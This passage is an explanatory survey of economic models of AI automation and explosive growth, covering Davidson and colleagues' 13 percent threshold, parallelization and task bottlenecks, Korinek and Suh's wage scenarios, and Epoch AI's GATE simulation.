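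Results this close to the threshold are sensitive to the model's assumptions, however. If the return to hardware research were 4 instead of 5, growth at 12 percent automation would be about 12 percent a year, less than half the figure in the table. The table's figures are also long-run growth rates for a fixed automated share, and the economy could take a long time to reach them.

### Simulations that reach infinity within 16 years

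The condition determines whether growth accelerates, but not how long the acceleration takes. Davidson and colleagues simulate the model using recent trends in AI progress to estimate the timing. The middle column of the table below gives the sum from their condition, which must exceed 1 for hyperbolic growth.

| Tasks AI does | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in every sector | 0.75 | Output doubles every year, but growth is not hyperbolic |
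| 15% in every sector | 1.13 | Output becomes infinite after about 16 years |
| 20% in every sector | 1.51 | Output becomes infinite after about 9 years |
| All software research and 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | Output becomes infinite after about 6 years |

The times for 15 and 20 percent come from the note to the paper's figure. The main text swaps them, even though more automation should shorten the wait.

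An economy that doubles every year grows by 100 percent a year, far above the 30 percent bar. So at 10 percent automation, growth in the simulation is explosive by one common definition but not by the one Davidson and colleagues use. Growth is also much faster than the 10.9 percent in the previous table, because the simulation starts with AI already improving very quickly.

Research inputs to software grow by 110 percent a year, which is roughly consistent with the other numbers. If the computing power needed for a given performance falls by two thirds in a year, software has become three times as efficient, a continuously compounded growth rate of 110 percent. With a return of about 1, research inputs have to grow about as fast as software improves. At 10 percent automation, the feedback multiplies growth from outside the loop about fourfold, so a very fast-growing input makes output grow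 very fast too.

Inputs can't keep growing at that pace for long without AI doing most of the research. Growth of 110 percent a year for 16 years would multiply them about 143,000 times. The simulations also assume unrealistic rates of investment. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI that the VoxEU column cites. Spending on chips could rise faster than the economy because it started as a small part of total investment, but it can't do so indefinitely because it can't exceed output.

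Appendix C of the paper contains a slower version of the simulation. According to the column, output may take many decades to become infinite if the feedback is only just strong enough.

A rough calculation with the hyperbolic growth equation shows how much the starting speed matters. Suppose human labour stays constant, capital keeps pace with output, and cumulative research grows at the same initial rate in every field. The strength of the feedback from output to growth, *e*, is then about 0.09 at 15 percent automation and 0.29 at 20 percent. If the economy initially grows at 3 percent a year, output becomes infinite after about 370 years at 15 percent automation and 115 years at 20 percent. The simulations give 16 and 9 years for the same automated shares and returns to research.

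Neither starting point gives a good forecast. AI hardware and software are improving far faster than 3 percent economic growth would imply, but the inputs behind that improvement can't keep growing as they do in the simulation. The dates are therefore much less reliable than the threshold, which doesn't depend on the starting speed.

The six-year result comes from a different mix of automation. Fully automating software research brings the sum to about 1, roughly the threshold for hyperbolic growth. Automating 5 percent of the other sectors adds 0.33, most of it from hardware research, so growth is hyperbolic as long as the return to software research is above 0.67. Growth reaches infinity sooner than with 20 percent automation everywhere, even though the sum is smaller, probably because better software immediately lets every existing chip do more work, while better hardware has to be built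 and paid for.

Davidson and colleagues describe this case as an illustrative, back-of-the-envelope calibration. Korinek has since mentioned an even shorter time, warning that fully automating AI research could set off a significant growth explosion within three years (Cole 2026, *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, a University of Virginia profile). The two figures may not measure the same thing, because a growth explosion could begin well before output approached infinity.

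### Can research absorb unlimited AI labour?

The simulations assume that research keeps speeding up as AI labour multiplies. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that this assumption, standard in growth models, is wrong. These models allow for diminishing returns, so doubling the number of researchers may less than double the rate of progress. But they also imply that with enough researchers, technology can advance at any speed.

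He gives the example of engineers trying to speed up production at a robot factory. They have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. With today's tools, no number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. A good simulator would let them test many changes at once, but somebody has to develop it first.

Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology, meaning anything that helps researchers divide up work, do it simultaneously and combine the results. In his model, the scarcer of research inputs and this technology limits progress. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the usual results hold. If it improves more slowly than research inputs grow but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential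 growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

AI research faces two such limits. Training runs and experiments include steps that must wait for earlier ones, and extra chips don't shorten the wait. AI researchers also need to avoid duplicating each other's work, and their biases are much more alike than those of a human team. But they can start with the same knowledge and share code and results, without needing years of education. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-off increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work at once.

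This objection weakens the simulations more than the idea of a threshold. Past data on hardware and software show how research responded when its inputs grew at historical rates, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if those inputs grew a thousandfold within a few years. Trammell still thinks automating research would probably produce a technological explosion, but he argues that the usual evidence for it, and especially for its timing, is incomplete.

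Researchers have barely studied how quickly parallelization technology improves. Trammell suggests giving progressively larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. This would show how many agents can work on a problem before additional ones start to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number.

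### The assumption that no task is a bottleneck

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that 13 percent may seem surprisingly low and that it depends on simplifying assumptions. The most important is the Cobb-Douglas formula. Under this formula, if AI does 13 percent of tasks, a millionfold increase in AI labour raises effective labour about sixfold, and another millionfold increase raises it sixfold again. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, no amount of AI labour could raise effective labour by more than about 32 percent, even after workers moved to the remaining tasks.

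The threshold applies to the output elasticity of AI labour within effective labour, which stays at 0.13 only if tasks combine in a Cobb-Douglas function. When tasks are complements, this elasticity falls as AI labour becomes abundant, and the feedback weakens. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, but they show that AI can offset them by taking over further tasks fast enough.

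Their column lists physical constraints on building computing power as another uncertainty. They describe their result as a claim about what is possible. Still, they argue the result can be checked, because economists can observe the labour share, the returns to research and the automated share. That is more convincing for the labour share than for the other two, because research input is hard to measure and tasks can be counted in many ways.

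Luk also objects that the model includes only the supply side of the economy. It doesn't explain why firms would innovate or whether people would want AI to provide everything. Some may prefer company or care from another person. If they want about the same amount of these services however cheap other goods become, a growing share of their spending will go to work that AI doesn't do.

He also asks how to reconcile the low threshold with more cautious research. Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity by a total of 0.7 percent over ten years, and the economist William Nordhaus concluded in 2021 that a singularity was about a century away. These results don't directly contradict the 13 percent threshold, which isn't tied to a date. AI could add little to productivity for a decade because it did few tasks or firms were slow to adopt it, and growth could still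 become hyperbolic later.

### Korinek's later work at Anthropic

Korinek is on leave from the University of Virginia and now works for Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models and has a commercial interest in the subject. He heads Transformative AI Economic Studies at the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute. According to a note to the column, he did the research behind the 13 percent threshold while he was at the university. All four authors were among the first signatories of a July 2026 statement in which more than 200 economists and technology leaders called for urgent work on the economics of transformative AI.

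His next paper, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), considers a shorter period and gives less dramatic numbers. It models the economic effects of AI between 2026 and 2030, including the time displaced workers spend looking for jobs in other occupations. Co-author Charles Jones also wrote the work with Tonetti that stresses bottlenecks. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and output grows by 15 percent a year. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth.

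The extreme scenario probably involves more automation than the 13 percent threshold requires in production. It automates almost half of cognitive work, which is more than 13 percent of all work if cognitive work makes up at least about 27 percent of the total. The scenario's growth rate of 15 percent is only half the rate commonly used to define explosive growth. These results are compatible because an economy can pass the threshold for hyperbolic growth years before its growth rate becomes extreme. The growth rate in 2030 also depends on how much computing power the economy has built and how quickly firms have adopted AI by then.

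NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) reports that the researchers don't predict which scenario is more likely. Korinek told NPR that AI will have no economic impact if nobody uses it, however capable it is.

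## How unautomated tasks limit growth

Davidson and colleagues' 13 percent threshold holds only if no task is a bottleneck. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, the tasks AI can't do limit total output. AI can still make the economy much richer, and growth can pass 30 percent a year for a time. But growth then depends on how quickly AI takes over more tasks, and it can't stay explosive unless the automated share keeps rising toward 100 percent.

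### Why unlimited output of some tasks is not enough

Aghion and colleagues call this "weak link" production and use the history of computing as a cautionary example. In 1943 the codebreaking machine Colossus performed about 500,000 operations a second. In 2016 the supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight was about 180 billion times as fast. Power plants became only modestly more efficient over the same decades, because the laws of thermodynamics limit how much of a fuel's heat they can turn into electricity. Economic growth did not accelerate as computers got faster, and it may have slowed.

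The economist William Baumol described the mechanism in 1967. When productivity in one sector rises quickly, its products get cheaper. If people don't buy much more of them, the sector's share of spending falls, and further improvements there matter less to the whole economy. This has happened to both farming and manufacturing in many countries.

In the CES formula, ρ is negative when the elasticity is below one, so a task's term in the average, *Xᵢ^ρ*, shrinks as people or machines do more of the task. If ρ is −0.65, doing 100 times as much of a task shrinks its term from 1 to 0.05, and doing a million times as much shrinks it to about 0.0001. Output rises as the average falls. But the other tasks' terms don't change, so however much of this one task gets done, the average can't fall to zero and output can't rise without limit.

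Aghion and colleagues imagine a superintelligence that becomes infinitely productive at some tasks but can't improve the rest. Output stays finite and may grow little afterwards. A lasting explosion therefore requires machines to do every task if the elasticity is below one. But if the elasticity is one, automating half the tasks in production and half in research can be enough for an explosion, depending on how much new ideas raise output and how quickly they get harder to find.

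The same limit applies within research. Suppose AI takes over a fixed share of research tasks and people do the rest. As machines become abundant, researchers become the scarce input, and automation has the same effect as a one-time increase in their number. Technology reaches a higher level, but its long-run growth rate does not change. If AI instead takes over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks every year, automation has an effect like that of a steadily growing research workforce, making growth permanently faster but not explosive.

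There is also reason to expect an elasticity below one in research. If it were above one, researchers would not be essential, and Aghion and colleagues show that accumulating ordinary machines could make growth explosive without further automation. Growth has not become explosive in two centuries of accumulating machines.

Even full automation might not make growth explosive. AI might remove one reason that research gets harder, by drawing on more of the existing literature than any person can, but it would not change how many useful ideas remain to be found. Some essential processes may also be close to physical limits, and these would hold back output even if machines ran them.

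### How high the ceiling is

If AI labour were unlimited, the share of tasks it could do would set a ceiling on effective labour. Suppose all tasks have equal weight and the workforce starts out spread evenly over them, with one unit of labour on each. AI then takes over a share *f*, and people move to the tasks that remain. Each of those tasks now gets 1/(1−*f*) units of human labour, and effective labour is

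*L = [f × (AI labour per automated task)^ρ + (1−f) × (1/(1−f))^ρ]^(1/ρ)*

When AI labour is unlimited, the first term falls to zero. Simplifying what is left, and writing it in terms of the elasticity σ, gives the ceiling:

*highest possible L = (1−f)^(−1/(1−σ))*

If people can't move between tasks, each remaining task still gets only one unit of labour, so the exponent is −σ/(1−σ) and the ceiling on output is lower. In the law firm from earlier, with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited drafting could double output, or quadruple it if the staff who used to draft documents switched to holding meetings.

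The table applies the two formulas to the elasticities of 0.3 and 0.5 used earlier, and to 0.606, which corresponds to a ρ of −0.65. All the figures are calculated from the formulas, not taken from a published simulation.

| Share of tasks AI does | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.606 | Elasticity 0.606, people can't move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 times | 2.0 times | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
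| 50% | 2.7 times | 4.0 times | 5.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 70% | 5.6 times | 11 times | 21 times | 6.4 times |
| 90% | 27 times | 100 times | 345 times | 35 times |

As AI automates more tasks, the ceilings on output rise slowly at first and then very steeply. If people did only 1 percent of tasks, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.606 would be more than 100,000 times the starting level. So if a few tasks always required people, output could not become infinite, but it could still increase enormously.

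Much of the gain comes from moving people between tasks. At 90 percent automation, this raises the ceiling tenfold, because the whole workforce concentrates on the remaining tasks, which only a tenth of workers did before. Retraining that many people would take years, and some might never switch, so the actual ceiling at any moment would lie between the values in the last two columns.

An economy also needs a lot of AI labour to get close to the higher limits. At 30 percent automation and an elasticity of 0.606, AI labour equal to ten times the human workforce would multiply effective labour by 2.3, which is most of the way to the limit of 2.5. At 90 percent automation, even AI labour equal to 100 times the workforce would multiply it by only 68, a fifth of the way to the limit. The remaining human tasks therefore soon hold output back when AI can do only a few tasks, but computing power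 may run short first when AI can do most of them.

### Growth depends on the speed of automation

The automated share of tasks sets a ceiling on output, and how fast output rises depends on how long automation takes. If AI labour is abundant in every task it can do, people move freely between tasks, and buildings and other capital grow in step with effective labour, then output rises by the same factor as the ceiling.

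With an elasticity of 0.606, going from no automation to 30 percent multiplies output by about 2.5. Growth averages about 20 percent a year if that takes five years, but less than 5 percent if it takes twenty. The table gives average growth for other shares and periods, again by simple arithmetic and excluding growth from any other source.

| Share of tasks AI does at the end | Reached in 5 years | Reached in 10 years | Reached in 20 years |
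|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% a year | 9% a year | 5% a year |
| 50% | 42% a year | 19% a year | 9% a year |
| 70% | 84% a year | 36% a year | 17% a year |
| 90% | 222% a year | 79% a year | 34% a year |

Whether growth becomes explosive depends on how quickly AI reaches a given share in this table, as well as on the share itself. For growth to average 30 percent a year, AI must automate 30 percent of tasks within about three and a half years, 50 percent within about seven, or 90 percent within about 22. If automation then stopped, the gain in output would remain, but growth would return to the rate other improvements could support.

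The fastest rows are unrealistic because the rest of the economy would have to expand as quickly as AI. If other capital did not grow and the labour share were 0.6, reaching 30 percent automation in five years would produce growth of about 11 percent a year instead of 20. The simulation model *GATE* (2025) therefore includes adjustment costs, which penalise very rapid investment.

Automating the same number of tasks each year adds more to growth as fewer human tasks remain. When the share of tasks done by AI rises from 0 to 1 percent, people work on 99 tasks instead of 100, and each task gets about 1 percent more labour. When the share rises from 90 to 91 percent, people work on nine tasks instead of ten, and each gets about 11 percent more. The effect on output is larger still, because the remaining human tasks are the ones that limit output.

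| Automated share at the start of the year | Growth from automating one more percentage point |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.6% |
| 30% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 70% | 9.0% |
| 90% | 31% |

If AI took over the same number of tasks every year, growth would keep accelerating until AI had taken over every task it could do. This might look like hyperbolic growth for some time, but it could end abruptly. For growth to stay steady, AI must take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. With an elasticity of 0.606, that fraction is 0.8 percent for annual growth of 2 percent, about 7 percent for growth of 20 percent, and about 10 percent for growth of 30 percent.

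### Can partial automation bring decades of fast growth?

The forum post *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* argues that growth can become explosive without full automation. The post adapts a simulation that Davidson built in 2023, in which the share of tasks AI can do depends on the computing power used in the largest AI training run so far. In Davidson's version, AI eventually does every task. The post caps the share, so automation proceeds as in Davidson's version until it reaches the cap and then stops permanently.

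| Maximum share of tasks AI can do | Highest yearly growth of world output | Length of double-digit growth |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | Permanent |
| 99% | 81% | 63 years |
| 95% | 71% | 47 years |
| 90% | 60% | 34 years |
| 80% | 44% | 14 years |
| 60% | 23% | 10 years |
| 40% | 12% | 5 years |
| 20% | 6% | None |

The results support the claim only when AI can do a very high share of tasks. At 90 percent or more, growth stays in double digits for decades. At 60 or 80 percent, it stays there for ten to 14 years, and at 20 percent it never reaches double digits. Peak growth passes 20 percent a year once the maximum share of tasks AI can do reaches a threshold somewhere between 40 and 60 percent, and it passes 30 percent a year at a threshold between 60 and 80 percent.

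The ceiling formula gives a rough check on these durations. With an elasticity of 0.606 and no other source of growth, a maximum share of 60 percent allows effective labour to rise tenfold, which is enough for 24 years of growth at exactly 10 percent a year. A maximum of 90 percent allows 61 years. The fast-growth periods in the post are shorter, partly because growth in the simulation rises far above 10 percent and so uses up the available gain sooner.

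In a second set of simulations, AI eventually automates every task, so no bottleneck is permanent, but some tasks are much harder to automate. If 30 percent of tasks require a million times more computing power than the rest, peak growth falls from 109 to 35 percent a year, and full automation comes 12 years after growth first reaches double digits. If half the tasks require a billion times more, that gap is 41 years, but growth stays above 10 percent throughout.

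The post gives several reasons why automation might stop. GPT-4 passed the American bar exam, but bar associations threatened the startup DoNotPay with criminal charges over its plan to use the model to advise a lawyer during a hearing. Consumers often prefer things made by people, and expensive buildings still employ doormen although automatic doors are common. Because growth depends on the AI that people deploy, tasks that AI could do can also limit growth if laws or customers reserve them for people.

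These simulations are better evidence for the pattern than for the exact figures. They use Davidson's assumption that AI can do steadily more tasks as training runs get larger, and that assumption largely determines how fast AI automates them. If companies took twice as long to put AI to work, the peaks would be lower and some of the double-digit growth would disappear, but the ceilings would not change.

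Erdil and Besiroglu also include production bottlenecks among nine arguments against explosive growth. They judge most of these arguments unlikely to be decisive, but say high confidence in explosive growth is unwarranted. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a review of the arguments, estimates about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. It argues that many claims about physical bottlenecks are weak because the world uses so little of its available resources. That is a reasonable reply to worries about energy or land, but it does not address tasks that laws or customers reserve for people.

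### How fast automation must go to sustain the feedback

The forum post limits the share of tasks but does not say how quickly AI must take them over to keep growth accelerating. Davidson and colleagues' 2026 paper supplies a condition for that. It concerns the output elasticity of AI labour, which sets the strength of the feedback. With an elasticity of substitution below one, two forces pull it in opposite directions:

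*AI's elasticity / people's elasticity = (f/(1−f))^(1/σ) × (human labour/AI labour)^((1−σ)/σ)*

The first factor rises when AI takes over more tasks, and the second falls when AI labour grows faster than human labour. Aghion and colleagues derive the same relationship for capital and labour income and describe it as a race.

The feedback keeps its strength only if the ratio of unautomated to automated tasks shrinks at least (1−σ) times as fast as AI labour grows relative to human labour, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. Under Cobb-Douglas, σ is 1, so automation can stop without weakening the feedback. The lower σ is, the faster automation has to proceed.

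Suppose the elasticity of substitution is 0.606 and AI does 20 percent of tasks in every sector. At first, AI supplies as much labour to each of its tasks as people supply to each of theirs, so its output elasticity is 0.20. AI labour then doubles every year while human labour stays the same. To keep AI's output elasticity at 0.20, the ratio of unautomated to automated tasks has to shrink by about 24 percent a year. The table shows the share of tasks AI must do to achieve this, and how the elasticity changes if AI's share stays at 20 percent.

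| Year | AI labour compared with the start | Share AI must do to keep its elasticity at 0.20 | AI's elasticity if its share stays at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 20% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 2 times | 25% | 0.14 |
| 2 | 4 times | 30% | 0.09 |
| 5 | 32 times | 49% | 0.03 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 79% | 0.003 |

Growth is hyperbolic only while AI's output elasticity is above about 0.13, given the returns to research that Davidson and colleagues use. If AI's share of tasks stays at 20 percent, its elasticity falls below that level after about 13 months. An economy could therefore pass the threshold and drop back below it even if AI keeps doing the same tasks.

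Faster growth in AI labour makes the condition harder to meet. At recent rates, growth in computing power and software efficiency would together multiply AI labour roughly tenfold a year. The share of tasks that AI automates would then have to rise from 20 percent to 38 percent within a year and to about 61 percent within two. If growth is hyperbolic, AI labour grows at an ever faster rate, so automation has to keep speeding up too.

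If humans always do some tasks, the economy must eventually stop meeting the condition for explosive growth. If AI can never do more than 90 percent of tasks, AI labour in the example above can grow about 9,000-fold relative to human labour before the automated share reaches its limit, which takes 13 years at one doubling a year. The output elasticity of AI labour then starts to fall, and the feedback drops below the threshold about a year later. If AI can never do more than half of all tasks, the automated share reaches its limit after only five years. In both cases, growth slows as effective labour approaches its ceiling, although the economy may by then have grown explosively for several years.

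### Wages when human tasks are scarce

If tasks that still need people are holding back output, the people who do them should earn high wages. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how wages change as AI approaches artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that can do every task people can do. The paper breaks work into pieces much smaller than the tasks on official job lists. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides, understanding students' questions and marking problem sets. In the model, machines take over these pieces in order of complexity, which can be measured by the computing power each one requires.

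As long as machines are plentiful compared with the tasks they can do, people work only on the tasks machines can't do. Their labour is scarce, so a worker earns more than a machine that does the same amount of work. Further automation then raises wages by using the plentiful machines for more tasks, which increases output, but it also lowers wages by pushing people into fewer tasks, where they compete with each other.

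At first, automation raises wages because the gain in output outweighs the competition between workers for the remaining tasks. As fewer tasks remain that only people can do, the competition outweighs the gain and wages fall. Eventually there are too few of these tasks to occupy everyone, so some people do work that machines can also do. At that point, a worker earns only as much as it costs to use a machine for the same work.

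In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, machines can do ten times as much work as people and the elasticity of substitution is 0.2. Wages rise steadily until machines do about 80 percent of tasks, and soon afterwards start to fall. By the time machines do 91 percent of tasks, wages have dropped about 85 percent from their peak, to their level before any automation. Output is by then 11 times its starting level. Workers would have had little warning of the fall, because wages rose for most of this period.

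Bottlenecks can disappear temporarily before automation is complete. While people have time to spare, they can do any task that isn't yet automated, so adding machines raises output without diminishing returns. The economy then grows as it would with full automation, until it has so many machines that labor for the remaining human tasks becomes scarce again.

Long-run wages depend on whether automation or investment is faster. In their simulations, Korinek and Suh assume an elasticity of 0.5, and saving behaviour and productivity that would let a fully automated economy grow by 18 percent a year. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, their formulas imply the following.

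| Fraction of remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 14% | 8% |
| More than 18% | None, after wages have collapsed |

At rates up to 9 percent, automation lags behind the supply of machines, so speeding it up raises wages. Above 9 percent, the economy can't build machines fast enough to keep up with automation, and people become less scarce. The threshold equals capital's 18 percent growth rate times (1−σ), the same factor as in Davidson and colleagues' condition. In both models, automating at this rate keeps the contribution of machines constant as their number grows.

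In one of four paths that Korinek and Suh simulate, machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Output grows by about 2 percent a year and wages keep rising, much as they did in advanced countries over the past century. In the second path, machines can do everything after 20 years, and wages rise slightly before collapsing. In the third, full automation takes five years and wages collapse after about three years. Once human labour is no longer scarce, output grows by 18 percent a year. With their parameter values, wages end up at about 36 percent of their starting level.

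The fourth path combines a burst of automation with a long tail of tasks that machines can't do, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons. Wages collapse as they do under rapid full automation, but investment continues. After about nine years, machines are so plentiful that human work is scarce again, and wages begin to recover. Low wages after a burst of automation would not prove that people had become permanently unnecessary.

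The recovery depends on being able to build more machines. If production also requires something in fixed supply, such as land or certain minerals, investment eventually stalls while automation continues. Korinek and Suh rerun the first path, with slow automation, giving such an input a 10 percent share of income. Wages peak after about ten years, and after 25 years human labour is no longer scarce. Output eventually stops growing too, because technology in this version of the model improves only through automation.

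The baseline model treats all workers as identical. When Korinek and Suh let workers differ in how easily machines can replace them, a shrinking group of superstars can earn ever higher wages while most workers lose out. Rising average wages would then show that some human tasks were still scarce, but not that most people were earning more.

Societies might also reserve some work for people after machines can do it. Korinek and Suh give the examples of priests and judges, and find that enough such jobs would keep wages rising even when full automation was technically possible. Slowing automation could benefit workers considerably, but the economy would give up a growing fraction of its potential output.

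## The GATE simulations of growth at each level of automation

Korinek and Suh chose the speed of automation themselves. In *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), the simulation model that Epoch AI released in March 2025, the speed depends on how much people invest in AI. Investment buys computing power, more computing power lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Economists call a quantity endogenous when a model's equations determine it.

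### From investment to computing power

Each year an imaginary decision-maker, whom economists call a social planner, divides the world's output between consumption and four kinds of investment: AI chips and data centres, research on better chips, research on better software, and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines.

The first three raise what Epoch AI calls effective compute, which is the number of calculations AI hardware can do in a year multiplied by a factor for software efficiency. If better software halves the calculations needed for every job, effective compute doubles.

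In *GATE*, the cost of extra chips rises steeply with the speed of expansion, because new chip factories have typically taken about two years to build. When expansion is already very fast, doubling the number of new chips in a year can cost up to 16 times as much. About 30 percent of the hardware wears out or becomes obsolete every year. By default, chips can become at most 100,000 times as cost-effective as in 2025, and software at most about 10,000 times as efficient.

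The research equations have the same form as those of Davidson and colleagues, but the input is money instead of effective labour. Epoch AI starts from similar returns to research, about 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software. It then multiplies them by 0.35 because it assumes that one percent more spending buys 0.35 percent more research labour. One percent more cumulative spending therefore improves hardware by about 1.8 percent and software by about 0.4 percent.

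### From computing power to automated tasks

The planner uses part of the effective compute to train AI systems and the rest to run them. Training determines which tasks AI can do. Epoch AI ranks all labour tasks from the easiest to the hardest to automate, without saying which real tasks they correspond to. The share that AI can do, *f*, rises with the logarithm of training compute:

*f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C − log C₀) / (log C₁ − log C₀)*

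*C* is the effective compute of the largest training run so far. AI can automate 10 percent of tasks until *C* reaches *C₀*, and the share then rises to 100 percent at *C₁*.

In the default settings, *C₁* is 10^36.5 operations. When Epoch AI wrote the paper, the largest training run, for Google's Gemini Ultra, had used about 5 × 10^25. Epoch AI places *C₀* 55 percent of the way from full automation down to that run, counting in powers of ten, at about 10^30.6. (One passage in the appendix gives 52 percent, which makes little difference.) Between *C₀* and *C₁*, every tenfold increase in effective compute lets AI do about another 15 percent of tasks.

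| Share of tasks AI can do | Effective training compute | Compared with *C₀* |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10^30.6 | 1 times |
| 30% | 10^31.9 | 21 times |
| 50% | 10^33.2 | 440 times |
| 70% | 10^34.5 | 9,100 times |
| 100% | 10^36.5 | 870,000 times |

The compute in the table includes an allowance for AI systems working longer on hard tasks. By default, this extra work can substitute for about 300 times more training, but the hardest tasks it makes possible then take 100,000 times more compute to run than they would with a fully trained system.

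The figure for full automation comes from a 2020 report in which Cotra compared AI training with the computation done by human brains and by evolution. Epoch AI considers values from 10^33 to 10^41 plausible. Depending on which value is correct, a tenfold increase in compute could automate about 11 to 22 percent of tasks.

The starting share of 10 percent is based on two rough pieces of evidence. Spending on computing had reached about 0.1 percent of world output by the 2000s, which in the model implies that computers were doing about 10 percent of tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimated that automation changed the task content of production by about 10 percent between 1987 and 2017.

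In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), an episode of their podcast, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin object that the model's curve linking computing power to automation is essentially made up, although it matters more than any other part. *GATE* has detailed evidence on the price of chips and the pace of software progress, but almost none on how many tasks a given amount of training automates.

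### From automated tasks to output

AI labour in a task is the computing power assigned to the task divided by the computing power needed to match one worker. Epoch AI assumes that matching one worker takes from 10^15 operations a year for the easiest task to 10^24 for the hardest. It estimates that the world had about 10^28 operations a year available for running AI at the start of 2025, which would be enough to do the work of ten trillion people at the easiest task but only 10,000 at the hardest.

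People move to the tasks that AI can't do, by default without any delay. Effective labour, *L*, combines all the tasks using the CES formula from earlier, and output is

*Y = A × L^0.65 × K^0.35*

The full equation can also include a fixed input such as land, but its default weight is zero. Total factor productivity, *A*, stays constant, so AI raises output only by adding labour.

The default value of the substitution parameter ρ is −0.65, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.61. Epoch AI chose it as a rough midpoint of published elasticities between 0.45 and 0.87. Those estimates measure how easily capital and labour replace each other in the whole economy, which may differ from how easily one labour task replaces another. The formula also gives every pair of tasks the same elasticity. Benzell questions how anyone could estimate it for tasks such as trimming a hedge and driving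 a bus, though Fradkin points out that macroeconomists often make this assumption.

The planner chooses investment over time to maximize the value of present and future consumption, discounting the future by 5 percent a year. In the default version, the planner knows in advance how much training each task requires. Investment can therefore surge years before AI produces much.

### Growth at 30, 50 and 70 percent automation

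Potlogea and Ho (2025), who both helped build GATE, report its simulated growth rates at several levels of automation in *AI and explosive growth redux*. In the default simulation, growth may exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do 30 percent of tasks. Growth passes 30 percent a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth, when AI can do roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks. They also ran a more cautious version with three add-ons that restrain investment and keep workers in their old tasks.

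| Share of tasks AI can do | Share of the tasks people did at the start | Growth in the default version | Growth with all three add-ons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | May exceed 20% | Not reported |
| 40% | 33% | Not reported | 12% |
| 50–70% | 44–67% | Passes 30% | Not reported |
| Around 100% | Around 100% | Above 30% | Passes 30% |

The second column excludes the 10 percent of tasks that computers can already do when the simulation begins. Out of every 100 tasks, people were still doing 90 at that point, and at 30 percent automation AI has taken over 20 of those, or 22 percent. Davidson and colleagues start counting from zero, so the second column is closer to their measure than the first is.

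The shares also refer to what AI can do, and the planner doesn't have to use AI for a task that would take too much computing power. But laws, customers and slow-moving firms don't limit AI use in the simulation, so AI probably does most of what it can do without too much computing power. In a real economy, use could lag well behind ability, and growth at the same level of ability would then be lower.

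### Why the same share can give different growth rates

The growth rates in the table come from particular simulated paths, so they also depend on how quickly AI reached each share of work automated, how much computing power was available to run the AI, and how much other capital people had built.

A rough calculation shows how much the speed of automation affects growth. Suppose AI goes from 10 to 30 percent of tasks in two years, AI labour is abundant in those tasks, and other capital doesn't grow. By the ceiling formula, effective labour rises 1.9-fold, which raises output by about 51 percent, or 23 percent a year. The default simulation happens to have the same growth rate for 2027. If the same rise in automation took ten years and capital kept pace, the resulting growth would average less than 7 percent a year.

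In GATE, if automation stopped permanently at 30 percent, growth would eventually fall to 0.25 percent a year, the default growth rate of the human workforce. In Davidson and colleagues' model, growth keeps accelerating even if AI's share stays at 15 percent forever.

The 30 percent in *GATE* can't be compared directly with Davidson and colleagues' 13 percent threshold for hyperbolic growth. Potlogea and Ho call growth above 30 percent a year explosive, but in their model the growth rate levels off after full automation, because output can then buy both capital and labour while *A* stays the same.

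Epoch AI held *A* constant partly because letting AI raise it would make growth hyperbolic for many parameter values, and future consumption would then have no upper bound. A planner who compares paths by adding up the value of consumption can't easily choose between such paths. According to the paper, holding *A* constant may make its growth estimates too low.

### Three add-ons that slow growth

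Potlogea and Ho consider the default predictions far too aggressive and use the add-ons to see what would restrain them. One add-on accounts for the benefits of research that go to others. If a company develops a better training method and its competitors copy it, the company receives only part of the gain and has less reason to invest. The add-on models this by making the planner act as if research spending were only a tenth of its actual size.

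The add-on barely changes AI investment in the first year. One likely reason is that extra research spending already has steeply diminishing returns in *GATE*. With the default exponent of 0.14, cutting research budgets to a tenth slows progress by only about 28 percent. The add-on also leaves the incentive to buy chips largely intact.

The second add-on makes investors uncertain about how far automation can go. In Potlogea and Ho's version, investors assign a 50 percent chance that AI will never do more than 30 percent of tasks and a 50 percent chance that it will eventually do all of them. Combined with the weaker incentive for research, this uncertainty lowers first-year AI investment from 24 to about 15 percent of world output.

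But AI always reaches full automation in the simulation. Once AI can do more than 30 percent of tasks, investors know the pessimistic view was wrong. By the time it can do 40 percent, their earlier doubts affect growth only because they left the economy with less computing power and less advanced technology. The simulation therefore shows how investors' mistaken fear of a stall in automation affects growth, not how an actual stall would.

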